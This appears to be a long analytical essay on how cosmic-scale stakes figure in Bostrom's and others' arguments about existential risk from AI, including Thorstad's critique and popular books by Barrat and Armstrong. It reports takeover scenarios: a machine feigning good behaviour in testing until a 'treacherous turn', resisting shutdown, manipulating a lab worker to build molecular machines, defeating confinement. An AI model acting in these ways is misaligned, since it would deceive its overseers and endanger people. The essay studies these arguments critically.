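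He also says that the argument could accommodate "some degree" of time discounting (giving later benefits less weight), but he doesn't say how much. If the discount rate is constant, it has to be tiny. At 1% a year, an endless future is worth only about 100 times its first year, so a one-point gain in the chance of success justifies a delay of about one year. For the same gain to justify a delay of ten million years, the rate would have to be around a ten-millionth of one per cent. Many philosophers think that any discounting of welfare is unjustified, so this may not trouble them, but an economist who applies an ordinary discount rate could not accept the argument.

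Bostrom assumes throughout the main argument that creating happy lives is good. He drops this assumption only at the end of the paper, where the survival of people already alive becomes the main concern and speed regains some of its appeal.

### How the cosmic claim entered writing on AI

Bostrom was worried about AI before he published the calculation. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he imagined a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He thought it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster from all causes combined below 25%, and added that even 1% would deserve very serious attention.

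The size of the cosmos is an aside in that paper. Bostrom gives several reasons for treating existential risks as a special category, including that we cannot learn from our mistakes and that markets will undersupply protection. He adds that counting future generations multiplies the harm, by an amount that depends on how much we discount their welfare. He mentions the part of the universe we could colonise mainly to say that eventually using it up would not count as a disaster. He also recommends maximising the probability of an "okay outcome", one without existential disaster, so *Astronomical Waste* gave a utilitarian derivation for advice he had offered a year earlier.

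However, a weaker claim about the future is a premise. Bostrom divides existential disasters into "bangs", which cause extinction suddenly, and "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", in which some form of life or civilisation continues but loses most of its potential. One crunch is "technological arrest", in which we never manage to become posthuman. Someone who cares about people alive today will fear a bang as much as Bostrom does, but may not see why technological arrest is so terrible.

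Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) does not use the waste calculation, although the two papers appeared in the same year. The benefits he expects from superintelligence include an end to disease and poverty, and an indefinite lifespan for us. He mentions space in passing, in a now famous example. A badly designed machine whose only goal is to make paperclips converts all of Earth into paperclip factories, "and then increasing portions of space". The loss of Earth is enough to make the case for designing the machine carefully, and the factories in space add nothing to it.

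In that essay, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", which is surprising for someone who ranked safety above speed. He reasoned that superintelligence could protect us from the misuse of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not protect us from superintelligence. Suppose that each technology carries a 10% risk of destroying us. If nanotechnology comes first, we face both risks, for a total of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total is 10%. Bostrom was still trying to minimise existential risk, and at the time he thought that meant hurrying. But the advantage disappears if haste raises the risk from superintelligence to 20%, and he gave no estimate of how much riskier a hurried project would be.

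Yudkowsky wrote the most influential early account of AI as a danger in its own right. He drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in 2006, and it appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He distinguishes a technical failure, in which the program doesn't do what its makers think it does, from a philosophical failure, in which it does what they intended but they intended the wrong thing. He also argues that a machine could kill people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

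The cosmic claim is also an aside in Yudkowsky's chapter. He discusses a proposal to train machines to value human happiness by showing them smiling faces, and asks whether a superintelligence built this way would cover the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles. The example would be just as alarming if the machine stopped at Earth. Near the end of the chapter, he suspects that humanity's real alternatives are to become smarter or go extinct, so human survival is the stake that matters to his argument.

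His employer, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), made the same case in a short paper for newcomers, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argue that human survival requires scarce resources and that a superintelligent machine might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own purposes. Such a machine might also pretend to be benevolent until it was too powerful to stop. They recommend research on machines whose goals stay benevolent as they improve themselves, and on ways to avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor would win.

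They look beyond Earth only in closing. They suggest that human intelligence may shape future civilisations "on a much larger scale than one planet", and that the values of those civilisations are at stake. This claim goes beyond a warning about extinction, and it may well explain why some of the authors chose this work. But their recommendations follow from the danger to human life, and they cite Bostrom's other two early papers but not *Astronomical Waste*.

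The enormous future finally becomes a premise in Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which concerns existential risk in general. He imagines a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, without space colonisation or software minds. If each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth

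10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

lives, which is a hundred million. Bostrom has deleted the cosmic claim himself in this version, and his conclusion survives. It does not survive the stricter deletion. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the same reduction would save 80 lives in expectation. That is still worth having, but whether it should be a global priority would depend on what it cost.

### How long the future is likely to last

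Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that mathematical mistakes make figures like these far too high. He accepts, for the sake of argument, the total view, on which every future life counts.

One of his objections concerns the size of the improvement Bostrom describes. A billion years is ten million centuries, each with its own existential risk. The probability of surviving the whole period is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000, where *r* is the risk per century. For this to reach even 10⁻⁸, *r* must be below about two in a million. Several prominent estimates put the risk for the present century at 15% to 20%. The apparently trivial change of 10⁻⁸ therefore requires later generations to become about a hundred thousand times safer than we are, which nobody alive now can bring about.

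We can reduce the risk in our own century, but survivors then have to face all the later ones. If *r* stays constant, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4 when *r* is 20% and 99 when it is 1%. Thorstad recalculates several published estimates of the number of future lives on this basis:

| Where people live | Lives if no catastrophe occurs | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 1% per century | Risk of 0.1% per century |
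|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, one billion people | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| The Solar System | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

If the risk is 20% per century, Earth's expected future shrinks from ten million billion lives to four billion. In this model, lowering this century's risk by *f* gains *f*/*r* centuries' worth of lives, where *r* is the risk per century. Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ would therefore be worth 50 lives instead of a hundred million.

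The galactic figures still look vast in the table, but only because Thorstad makes the generous assumption that the population is spread evenly over time. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so crossing it takes a thousand centuries even at the speed of light. With a risk of 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long is about one in 23,000, and with a risk of 20% it is effectively zero. Constant risk reduces the cosmic stakes more than the nearer ones because most of the cosmic value would come so late.

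Thorstad also shows that the long-term case for reducing any one danger is weaker when the total risk from all dangers is higher. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of spending $250 billion to lower the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. On their most favourable model, saving a year of life cost between 13 cents and $5. Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% per century and assumes that the spending reduces risk only in the present century. The cost then rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. If the total risk is 1%, the cost is between $13 and $50, which is again lower than that of the charities.

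Defenders can reply that risk may not stay constant. Thorstad acknowledges this exception, known as the Time of Perils Hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. If risk falls to one in a million per century after the present century, Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth about ten million lives, a tenth of his original figure. Even if the hypothesis has only a 1% chance of being true, the expected value is still about 100,000 lives, because the small chance of a very long future accounts for most of the average.

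AI matters more here than most other dangers. Preventing one pandemic leaves the risk of nuclear war unchanged, but Bostrom thought a well-designed superintelligence could help reduce or eliminate the other existential risks. If he was right, successful alignment might itself end the time of perils. This is a coherent answer to Thorstad, but it adds a substantial empirical premise. Nobody has observed a civilisation making itself permanently safe, and a one-in-a-million risk per century would make humans far safer than the typical mammal species, which lasts about a million years.

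Thorstad's remaining objection is that having room for more people does not mean they will be born. The average number of children per woman has fallen from over five in 1965 to about 2.3. He cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66 and, even without a catastrophe, only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Settlers in space might also pause to fill each planet before moving on. When he allows a thousand years per planet in a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, the long-term project beats present-day health spending only if extinction risk is below about 0.145% per century, down from 1.34%.

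These projections concern beings that reproduce by having children. Software could multiply by copying itself using almost no resources, so a falling birth rate is poor evidence about the population of minds in Bostrom's first calculation. That reply works only if the copies are conscious, unlike Good's zombies, and have lives worth living.

### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Some people suspect that the method is at fault when a 1% chance of a very long future dominates a calculation, and Bostrom gives them a good example. He estimates that the future could contain 10⁵² lives of ordinary length if minds can run on computers. He then supposes that this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, and calculates that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth 10³⁰ lives. On this reasoning, we should let any number of living people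 die if doing so slightly reduced existential risk, a probability that nobody could ever measure.

Bostrom himself illustrated the problem in a short dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. Pascal doubts the promise, but the mugger can always raise the reward until the expected value is high enough. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough prize can justify any sacrifice, however unlikely the prize is. Bostrom's claim that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of colonisation outweighs its timing has the same form as the mugger's argument.

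We could ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but that also has odd results. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and ten million people can each lower the risk of a catastrophe by one in ten million. Together they could prevent it for certain, yet each would be entitled to do nothing. There is no agreed way to avoid both fanaticism and this kind of neglect.

People who worry about AI often answer the charge of fanaticism by saying that their probabilities are not tiny, and that it is reasonable to take precautions against a 5% or 10% chance of disaster. This is true, but the chance that a particular grant or research paper prevents a catastrophe may be minute even when the chance that AI causes one is alarming. A funder who counts only living people can judge the work like any other safety measure, by whether it saves enough lives for its price, but counting 10⁵² future lives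 would justify funding almost anything. That is a good reason to distrust the number when a real decision depends on it.

### Whether the future would be good

The calculation multiplies the number of lives by their average value. If that value is negative, colonising the supercluster would be the worst thing that ever happened. Bostrom assumes the lives would be worth living, because a civilisation advanced enough to settle other stars could probably make its citizens' lives at least minimally so. But it might not choose to. Rich countries could easily afford to treat farm animals better but don't, and the people who rule a galaxy might care as little about the minds running on their computers.

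The sums are sensitive to this doubt. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a good future and a 40% chance of a bad one with equally many lives, each twice as bad as a good life is good. The expected value per life is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and adding more galaxies makes the total worse. A strict utilitarian who believed these figures would have to regard painless extinction as an improvement. The figures are invented, but Bostrom's confidence that the average would be positive is not based on measurement either.

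Part of the answer is that Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers terrible futures as well as empty ones. His examples in *Existential Risks* include a superintelligence that serves only its owners' values. But this makes the advice harder to follow, because actions that keep humanity alive may not make the future better.

Deflecting an asteroid, for example, preserves whatever future we would otherwise have had. Alignment work may change which future we get by influencing the goals of the machines that help build it. Someone pessimistic about the far future could therefore have a long-term reason to work on alignment but none to deflect the asteroid. They would probably still want to deflect it, because it would kill eight billion people.

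## What the cosmic endowment does in Bostrom's Superintelligence

Bostrom's early papers mostly discussed the danger from AI separately from the size of the cosmos. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) discussed the two together. He argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could cause an existential catastrophe, and he estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ human lives. Those lives would depend on the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use.

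Superintelligence sometimes uses the cosmic endowment to forecast what a machine would take, and sometimes to measure what we would lose if the machine had the wrong goals. The forecast doesn't depend on the galaxies being valuable, and they could be valuable even if no machine ever left Earth.

### The premises

Bostrom spreads his central argument over several chapters. It comes to five premises and a conclusion:

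1. Once machines reach roughly human ability, they may become far more intelligent than people in a short time (a fast takeoff).
2. The first superintelligence may then gain a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority to take complete control of the world.
3. Almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake (the orthogonality thesis).
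4. Agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation (the instrumental convergence thesis).
5. The obvious safeguards, such as testing the machine or confining it, would probably fail against a superintelligence.
6. Therefore an existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, meaning one to expect unless people make a special effort to prevent it.

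Bostrom models the takeoff with a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At first, human engineers supply the effort. Once the machine can do their job, the effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, each improvement speeds up the next and growth is exponential. But the easy improvements may come first, leaving harder ones for later. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and the machine improves at a steady pace. Bostrom thought recalcitrance could well be low at the crucial stage, but he was guessing, since nobody had built such a machine.

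A fast takeoff matters because it could leave one project far ahead of all the others. Bostrom borrows a scenario from Yudkowsky in which the machine works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order, and gets somebody to mix the vials that arrive, by payment or trickery. The mixture assembles itself into primitive molecular machines, which build better ones. Bostrom warns readers not to dwell on the details, since a superintelligence would presumably find a better plan. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the chapter, reports that the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. This is a serious objection, since the most intelligent people are not usually the most powerful. Bostrom can reply that a superintelligence would exceed them by much more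 than they exceed the rest of us, but that doesn't establish how much power the difference would bring.

Bostrom supplements the orthogonality thesis, which only concerns what is possible, with a claim about what is likely. He thinks it is technically much easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one whose goal is to promote human welfare. A project that made no special effort to give its machine a humane goal might therefore build one with a simple and alien goal.

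Even a machine with the harmless-sounding goal of calculating pi would have reason to acquire resources, since more computers would let it calculate more digits. It would also have reason to deal with anyone who might interfere, since it could calculate nothing if somebody switched it off. People are therefore potential threats to it as well as raw material. Bostrom allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might rewrite its own goals so that others could trust its promises, or accept its own shutdown because it expected the engineers to build a successor with similar goals.

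Bostrom argues that testing a machine in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well is not a reliable safeguard, because a machine with bad goals would also behave well in order to get out. He calls the moment when it stops pretending the "treacherous turn". He imagines decades in which driverless cars have fewer accidents and military robots hit fewer civilians as they become more intelligent. Everyone concludes from good data that smarter machines are safer, and the conclusion holds until a machine is smart enough to see the advantage of deceiving its testers.

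Giving the machine a better goal is hard. A machine told to make us smile might paralyse our faces into permanent grins, and one told to make us happy might put electrodes in our brains. In *Critique of Superintelligence*, a series of posts for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), James Fodor objects that no machine with human common sense would interpret its instructions so stupidly. He argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses. In the premise about takeoff, it is a single quantity that can grow exponentially. When Bostrom describes the machine hacking, persuading and doing research, it covers the whole range of human abilities. In the orthogonality thesis, it is only skill at prediction and planning. Fodor thinks a mind with the whole range of human abilities would also reflect on its goals, and would be very unlikely to remain devoted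 to paperclips.

The objection is stronger against the takeoff than against the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence consists of many separate skills, improving one may not improve the others, and there is no single quantity to put into the equation. But understanding what people want is different from wanting it. In an interview with Andy Fitch in *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom points out that "empathy" can mean either reading other people's minds or caring about what is in them, and that some psychopaths are good at the first but don't do the second. A machine could therefore understand that its makers did not want electrodes in their brains and still not care.

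None of the premises mentions other planets, but the conclusion mentions "existential catastrophe", which Bostrom defines to include the loss of our future potential. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's reasoning, describes the catastrophe simply as the extinction of human civilisation. It says the machine would have the power to control any resources on Earth, including humans.

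### The size of the endowment

The endowment first appears in a chapter about power, where Bostrom asks how much a superintelligence could eventually achieve if nobody opposed it. He answers that it could launch one self-copying probe, whose descendants would settle the reachable universe and carry the machine's original goals with them. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, the probes could never reach the most distant stars. They could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars at half the speed of light, and about 2 × 10²⁰ at 99% of the speed of light.

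He then estimates how many lives those stars could support. If one star in ten has a habitable planet, and each such planet supports 10¹⁶ lives, his 2013 estimate for Earth, the total would be about 10³⁵. Housing people in huge rotating cylinders in space would raise it to perhaps 10⁴³.

The largest figure assumes that people can exist as software. A shell of solar collectors around a star like the sun could power 10⁴⁷ computer operations per second, and a typical star shines for about 10¹⁸ seconds. Bostrom takes 10¹⁸ operations per second as the cost of running one human mind, so a century of life costs about 10²⁷ operations. With 10²⁰ stars, that gives

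10²⁰ × 10⁴⁷ × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10²⁷ = 10⁵⁸

lives. He calls this a lower bound, because a later civilisation might compute more efficiently or wait until the universe is colder. He also assumes that no alien civilisation has taken the stars already. (His 2003 calculation covered only the Virgo Supercluster.)

Two assumptions make the number large, and they are easy to confuse. One is that our descendants will leave the Solar System, and the other is that they will be software. Running Bostrom's figures for a single star separates them:

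| How people live | Lives around one star | Lives around all reachable stars |
|---|---|---|
| As biological humans on a planet | 10¹⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| As software | 10³⁸ | 10⁵⁸ |

A civilisation of software minds that never left its own star would contain about a thousand times as many lives as a biological human civilisation spread across every star we could reach. To reject the astronomical numbers, a sceptic who says we will never colonise space must therefore also doubt that software could be conscious, or that creating so many happy minds would be valuable.

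Bostrom ends the calculation by imagining all the happiness in one of these lives as a single teardrop of joy. The tears could refill Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia, and he says it is really important to make sure that they are tears of joy. Here he shifts from using the figures to measure how much any agent could reach, whatever its goals, to using them to count people whose happiness we ought to secure. He makes this shift in two sentences and gives no argument there for the claim that failing to create these people would be a loss.

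### The endowment as a forecast

Bostrom argues that a machine with mature technology could use more matter and energy for almost any goal, even a modest one, so it would not necessarily stop acquiring resources as people usually do. One successful probe would be enough to give it access to distant stars. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use resources from other stars to power computers that planned for that planet, or to build fortifications around it. He makes exceptions for machines that lack the technology or face powerful rivals.

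Putting a limit in the goal may not help. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so after making them it counts them again, inspects each one for defects, and builds more computers to check its own reasoning. Telling it to accept any plan with a 95% chance of success may not help either, because the first such plan it thinks of might be the same enormous one. Bostrom leaves open the possibility of a solution, such as a goal that penalises large effects on the world, but he thinks it is much easier to believe one has found a solution than to find one.

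Bostrom describes several ways people could die that would still apply if the forecast were wrong, either because interstellar probes don't work or because the machine has no use for other stars. The machine might attack people to remove the only beings able to stop it. If it were sure that nobody could stop it, it might instead kill them by covering Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computers, without bothering to attack. Bostrom also reuses his 2002 example of a machine that turns the Solar System into a calculating device.

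The machine would not need most of Earth to kill people, since killing them requires much less than replacing everything around them. In the scenario with the vials, it starts with an internet connection and one gullible person.

A machine that places no value on people has no reason to leave us even one of the 2 × 10²⁰ stars it could have, because doing so would still be a tiny loss. Bostrom also notes that the more remote regions drift permanently out of reach over billions of years. If one ten-billionth of the stars go out of reach each year, about 600 go every second. A machine trying to get as many stars as possible would therefore gain by destroying the Solar System if that let it launch its probes one second earlier.

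So the forecast gives a certain kind of machine an extra motive for treating us badly. Without the forecast, the machine would lack that motive, but it could still need local materials and expect us to interfere. The risk of extinction may then be somewhat lower, but the argument for that risk has the same form.

Fodor makes the strongest case that the argument does depend on cosmic expansion. His reconstruction includes the premises that a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage would probably capture all or most of the cosmic endowment, and that it would use it in ways incompatible with our values. If the first premise is false, his "AI Doom Scenario" does not occur.

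He gives two reasons for doubting it. First, if a superintelligence can have almost any goal, it can have one that rules out expansion, such as preserving unspoiled nature, using few resources or staying inside the Solar System, and developers might well choose such a goal. Second, he thinks the universe is so old and large that our machine would almost certainly not be the first to spread.

We know too little about alien life to be that confident. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that once we account for our uncertainty about the origin of life, there is a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe. If Fodor is right and another civilisation a billion light-years away already controls most of the stars, the machine would get a smaller share of the cosmos, but the people it killed on Earth would be no better off.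 Help could not reach them for at least a billion years. Fodor himself accepts that an uncontrolled AI could do great harm on Earth and spread to neighbouring stars.

His premise is therefore stronger than the argument for extinction requires. The argument requires only that a dominant superintelligence would take control of the resources people depend on, or would act against people because they might interfere. Everything Fodor says about aliens is compatible with this weaker premise.

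The possibility of self-limiting goals is a better objection because it applies to Earth as well as to space. A machine that tried to use as few resources as possible might leave most people alone. If developers could reliably give machines goals like this, the instrumental convergence thesis would be much less alarming. The difficulty is doing so reliably. The makers of the million-paperclip machine also meant its goal to be limited, and a machine devoted to preserving unspoiled nature might treat people as the main threat to it.

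### The endowment as a measure of loss

Bostrom also mentions the endowment when he discusses which goals we should give a superintelligence if we could give it any. If one machine decides how the endowment is used, choosing its goal amounts to choosing the future, and he doubts that people today know enough to choose well. One proposal, which he takes from Yudkowsky, is "coherent extrapolated volition". The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought and matured further, and act on whatever those wishes had in common.

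It therefore matters whose wishes are counted. Bostrom admits that one might prefer not to let the cosmic endowment depend on the better nature of the seven billion people then alive. But people who are keen to exclude others may have worse motives than the people they exclude. He adds that a project building superintelligence exposes everyone to an enormous risk, and that the only adequate compensation is a share in the benefits. The endowment is large enough to share. If the reachable stars were divided equally among seven billion people, each person would get between about 900 million and 30 billion. Someone who wanted to live extremely well would have little reason to fight for more, although someone who wanted to maximise the number of happy minds still would.

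That person might not be safe to put in charge. Bostrom considers telling the machine to do what is morally right, and asks what would happen if morality required producing the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine might convert the reachable universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to generate pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human brains generate pleasure inefficiently, so we would probably all die.

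Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine converts everything except the Milky Way, where we could build civilisations that lasted for billions of years. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, about one in two billion of those he counts as reachable, so the loss of pleasure would be proportionally tiny. He says he would be inclined to prefer this, and accepts that it means not always giving morality absolute priority over our own survival.

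In this example the machine follows its instructions, which came from a respectable moral theory. The danger to living people comes from valuing the endowment without limit. Someone who did not value filling the galaxies would not have given the machine this goal.

If a machine left us the Milky Way and turned everything else into paperclips, the human race could live happily among 100 billion stars and still suffer an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, which includes the loss of most of our potential. Most people would consider this outcome an astonishing success. Without the value of the endowment, his conclusion would still cover futures in which the machine kills or enslaves people, but not those in which they merely fail to inherit the universe.

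One of Bostrom's worries does not depend on the cosmic endowment, even though the victims are not human. A superintelligence might learn about psychology by running trillions of detailed simulations of people, experimenting on them and then deleting them. If the simulations are conscious, the harm could exceed that of any genocide in history. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". The simulated people would not have existed otherwise, but many people who see no loss in failing to create a happy mind think it is wrong to create a miserable one. A machine might have enough computing power to run these simulations without leaving Earth.

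### Whether the problem keeps its priority

Bostrom calls the prospect of superintelligence quite possibly the most important and daunting challenge humanity has ever faced. The reason he gives in the preface is that our fate might come to depend on machines, as the fate of gorillas now depends on us, and that we would probably get only one chance. On the last page, he describes our main moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular perspective, as reducing existential risk and making good use of the cosmic endowment. The claim in the preface therefore rests only on human survival, while the later one depends on the endowment and, as Bostrom acknowledges with his qualification, on a contested moral view.

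He described both stakes in the interview with Fitch. He said that humans wiped out the Neanderthals, which is some reason to worry about creating a species more intelligent than our own. A few sentences later, he described the failure he feared as paperclips in place of happy and very long-lived posthuman civilisations spreading across the universe.

Without the endowment, how much priority the risk deserves depends on how likely the argument is to be correct. If each of the five premises has a 50% chance of being true given the earlier ones, there is about a 3% chance that all five hold. If that meant the death of everyone alive, the expected toll would be 250 million people. If research costing $100 million could remove 1% of the danger, it would save 2.5 million lives in expectation, at $40 each, which very few other uses of money could match.

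A sceptic who gives each premise a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000 for all five, and an expected toll of 80,000. The same research would then save 800 lives at $125,000 each. A government that values a life at $10 million should still pay for it, but a donor could save many more lives by giving to the best health charities. At 1% for each premise, the research would save less than a hundredth of a life and nobody should fund it. (The reduction of 1% is the weakest number here, because nobody knows what safety research achieves per dollar.)

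With 10⁵⁸ lives at stake, none of these differences would matter, because even the most sceptical figures would leave an expected benefit of 10⁴⁶ lives. Fodor points out that defenders can answer all his other objections this way, granting that each premise is unlikely but still saying that the problem deserves most of our attention. He also acknowledges that the part of his reconstruction where effective altruists compare causes by expected value comes from their movement and barely appears in the book.

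Fodor has found a real dependence on the cosmic endowment, but it is in the argument for spending heavily on the problem even if a superintelligence is extremely unlikely to kill everyone. Bostrom's case that a superintelligence might kill everyone doesn't rely on the endowment, and a reader who finds the premises of that case plausible doesn't need the argument about spending.

### Whether the advice on timing survives

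In the chapter on strategy, Bostrom contrasts the person-affecting view with an impersonal one, which also counts the happy people a policy would bring into existence. He states the practical difference in the heading "The person-affecting perspective favors speed".

He reasons that nearly everyone now alive will die within a century anyway. A superintelligence that turned out well could probably cure diseases and ageing, so people alive today might live enormously longer if it arrived in time. Those who die during a delay lose that chance. Future people lose nothing comparable, because the stars will still be there for their descendants.

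About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If a successful superintelligence would give everyone alive a very long life, a delay is worth it for living people only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points for each year of delay. A reduction of one percentage point would justify waiting about sixteen months, or longer if success is unlikely to begin with, because people who die during the wait then lose less. In the 2003 calculation, the same reduction justified a delay of ten million years. Bostrom returned to this comparison in 2026 with more detailed models.

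Removing the endowment changes the advice a great deal here. A person who counts the endowment should accept almost any delay that makes the outcome safer, provided the delay brings no new dangers. Bostrom describes a wise and united humanity that already has everything it needs to reach the stars eventually. Natural disasters are rare enough that it would not need to hurry. It would put off dangerous technologies, including machine intelligence, while it improved its education and how it makes collective decisions. Someone with the person-affecting view might find this intolerable, since everyone now alive would be dead long before the preparations ended.

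The preference for speed also depends on the assumption that superintelligence would greatly extend our lives. Someone who doubts this, or who wants only an ordinary lifespan for everyone now living, has much less reason to hurry. A delay would make them wait longer for better medicine and cheaper goods, but a catastrophe would deprive eight billion people of the decades they expected to live. So they may be nearly as cautious as someone who values the endowment, though for a different reason.

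Bostrom argues that some method of control has to be in place before a machine becomes superintelligent, because a machine with a decisive strategic advantage would not let us install one afterwards. If he is right, this order matters as much for a person in a hurry as for a patient one, but the person in a hurry has less time to solve the problem. Bostrom now writes on his website that we could have used the years since the book to prepare, but mostly didn't.

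## Extinction and cosmic futures in popular AI books, 2013 to 2017

*Superintelligence* sold well for an academic book, but many people encountered its argument in shorter or more accessible works. Between 2013 and 2017, a documentary maker, a mathematician, a statistician and a physicist each published a warning about advanced AI for general readers. They took most of their case for the risk from the same few people, chiefly Good, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, but differed much more about what humanity stood to lose.

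### The end of the human era

In *Our Final Invention* (2013), the earliest of these books, the American filmmaker James Barrat argued that companies and governments were racing to build machines as capable as humans. He argued that these machines would improve themselves, and people would then face a rival they could not outwit. He relied on Omohundro's early version of the instrumental convergence thesis. Omohundro's example was a robot built only to play chess. It can't win games while it is off, and it will win more of them with more computers, so unless its designers take special care, it has reasons to resist its owners.

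Barrat also worried that nobody understands what happens inside a neural network between the numbers engineers can read and the answers they can understand. He inferred that such systems can never be "truly and verifiably" safe. That goes too far as it stands, since doctors can estimate a medicine's risks well without knowing how it works, by giving it to enough people. Unlike a medicine, though, a machine might notice that it is being tested, as Bostrom feared, and then its good behaviour would be much weaker evidence of safety.

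A review of Barrat's book, headed *Our Final Invention*, quotes his statement of the stakes: "our species is going to mortally struggle with this problem". One of the book's sixteen chapters is called "The End of the Human Era", and no chapter title mentions space. Removing cosmic stakes from his argument would change almost nothing. Counting only people now alive would also weaken it little, because Barrat expected the machines within decades, when the struggle could kill many of those people.

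Reviewers read the book as a warning about extinction. The subtitle of Bailey's *Is Skynet inevitable?* includes "the possibility of human extinction". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, wrote in an endorsement on Macmillan's page for *Our Final Invention* that the issue was "whether our species can survive". Endorsements are poor evidence of what the average reader thought, because publishers choose them to sell books, but they do show which stake the publisher expected to attract buyers.

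Tallinn also had a more personal reason to worry about AI, which didn't depend on the fate of the galaxies. The columnist Miller reported that Tallinn, then 41, thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Each of those causes about a fifth of deaths in rich countries. Taken literally, his view implied that his chance of being killed by AI was about 20% or more, roughly twice Ord's later estimate of the existential risk from AI over a whole century. The implied figure would be lower if he expected medicine to improve, as he may have.

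In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Berke left even extinction out of the argument, observing that we don't have to imagine a doomsday to see how hard it is to build safety and security into digital tools. This is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Barrat's. He told Smithsonian Magazine, in *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, that we must develop a science for understanding superintelligent machines before we share the planet with them. With ordinary tools, people can build first and learn from the accidents. Barrat's advice to develop the science first makes sense only if an early accident might be too big to recover from, so it depends on the risk of extinction or something nearly as bad.

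### Losing the steering wheel

Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. He wrote the short book *Smarter Than Us* (2014) for Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it he warned readers against picturing the Terminator, a killer robot from films that frightens us for the same reasons bears do. People control the future because they are clever, and once machines are cleverer, according to the book's blurb, "we'll be handing them the steering wheel".

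Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes*, a collection of passages copied out by readers, contains the main steps of Armstrong's argument. He considers the skills of socializing, developing technology and making money. He argues that a machine that was superhuman at any one of them would probably soon dominate the world, and that a machine that reached the human level would soon pass it. He concludes that if anyone programs even one of these skills into a computer, "AIs or AI-empowered humans" will come to control the world. People would hand over more and more decisions until they made only a few, and the machine could manipulate whoever was still nominally in charge.

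A single skill may not be enough. Large companies are better at making money than any individual, and they still mostly obey courts and tax collectors. Armstrong could reply that companies consist of people, who want time off and can go to prison, whereas an owner can copy a program thousands of times and run the copies day and night. Davis asked of Bostrom's book how much power such advantages would bring, and Armstrong doesn't settle that question either.

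For Armstrong the main loss is control, which differs from extinction because people might live comfortably for a long time under machines that made all the important decisions. Losing control becomes frightening because, he adds, human values are complicated and easy to leave out. A machine that preserved everything we care about except consciousness would have preserved almost nothing of value. He therefore thinks a safe machine would have to be "much, much more moral than us", and that programming one seems to require solving nearly all of moral philosophy.

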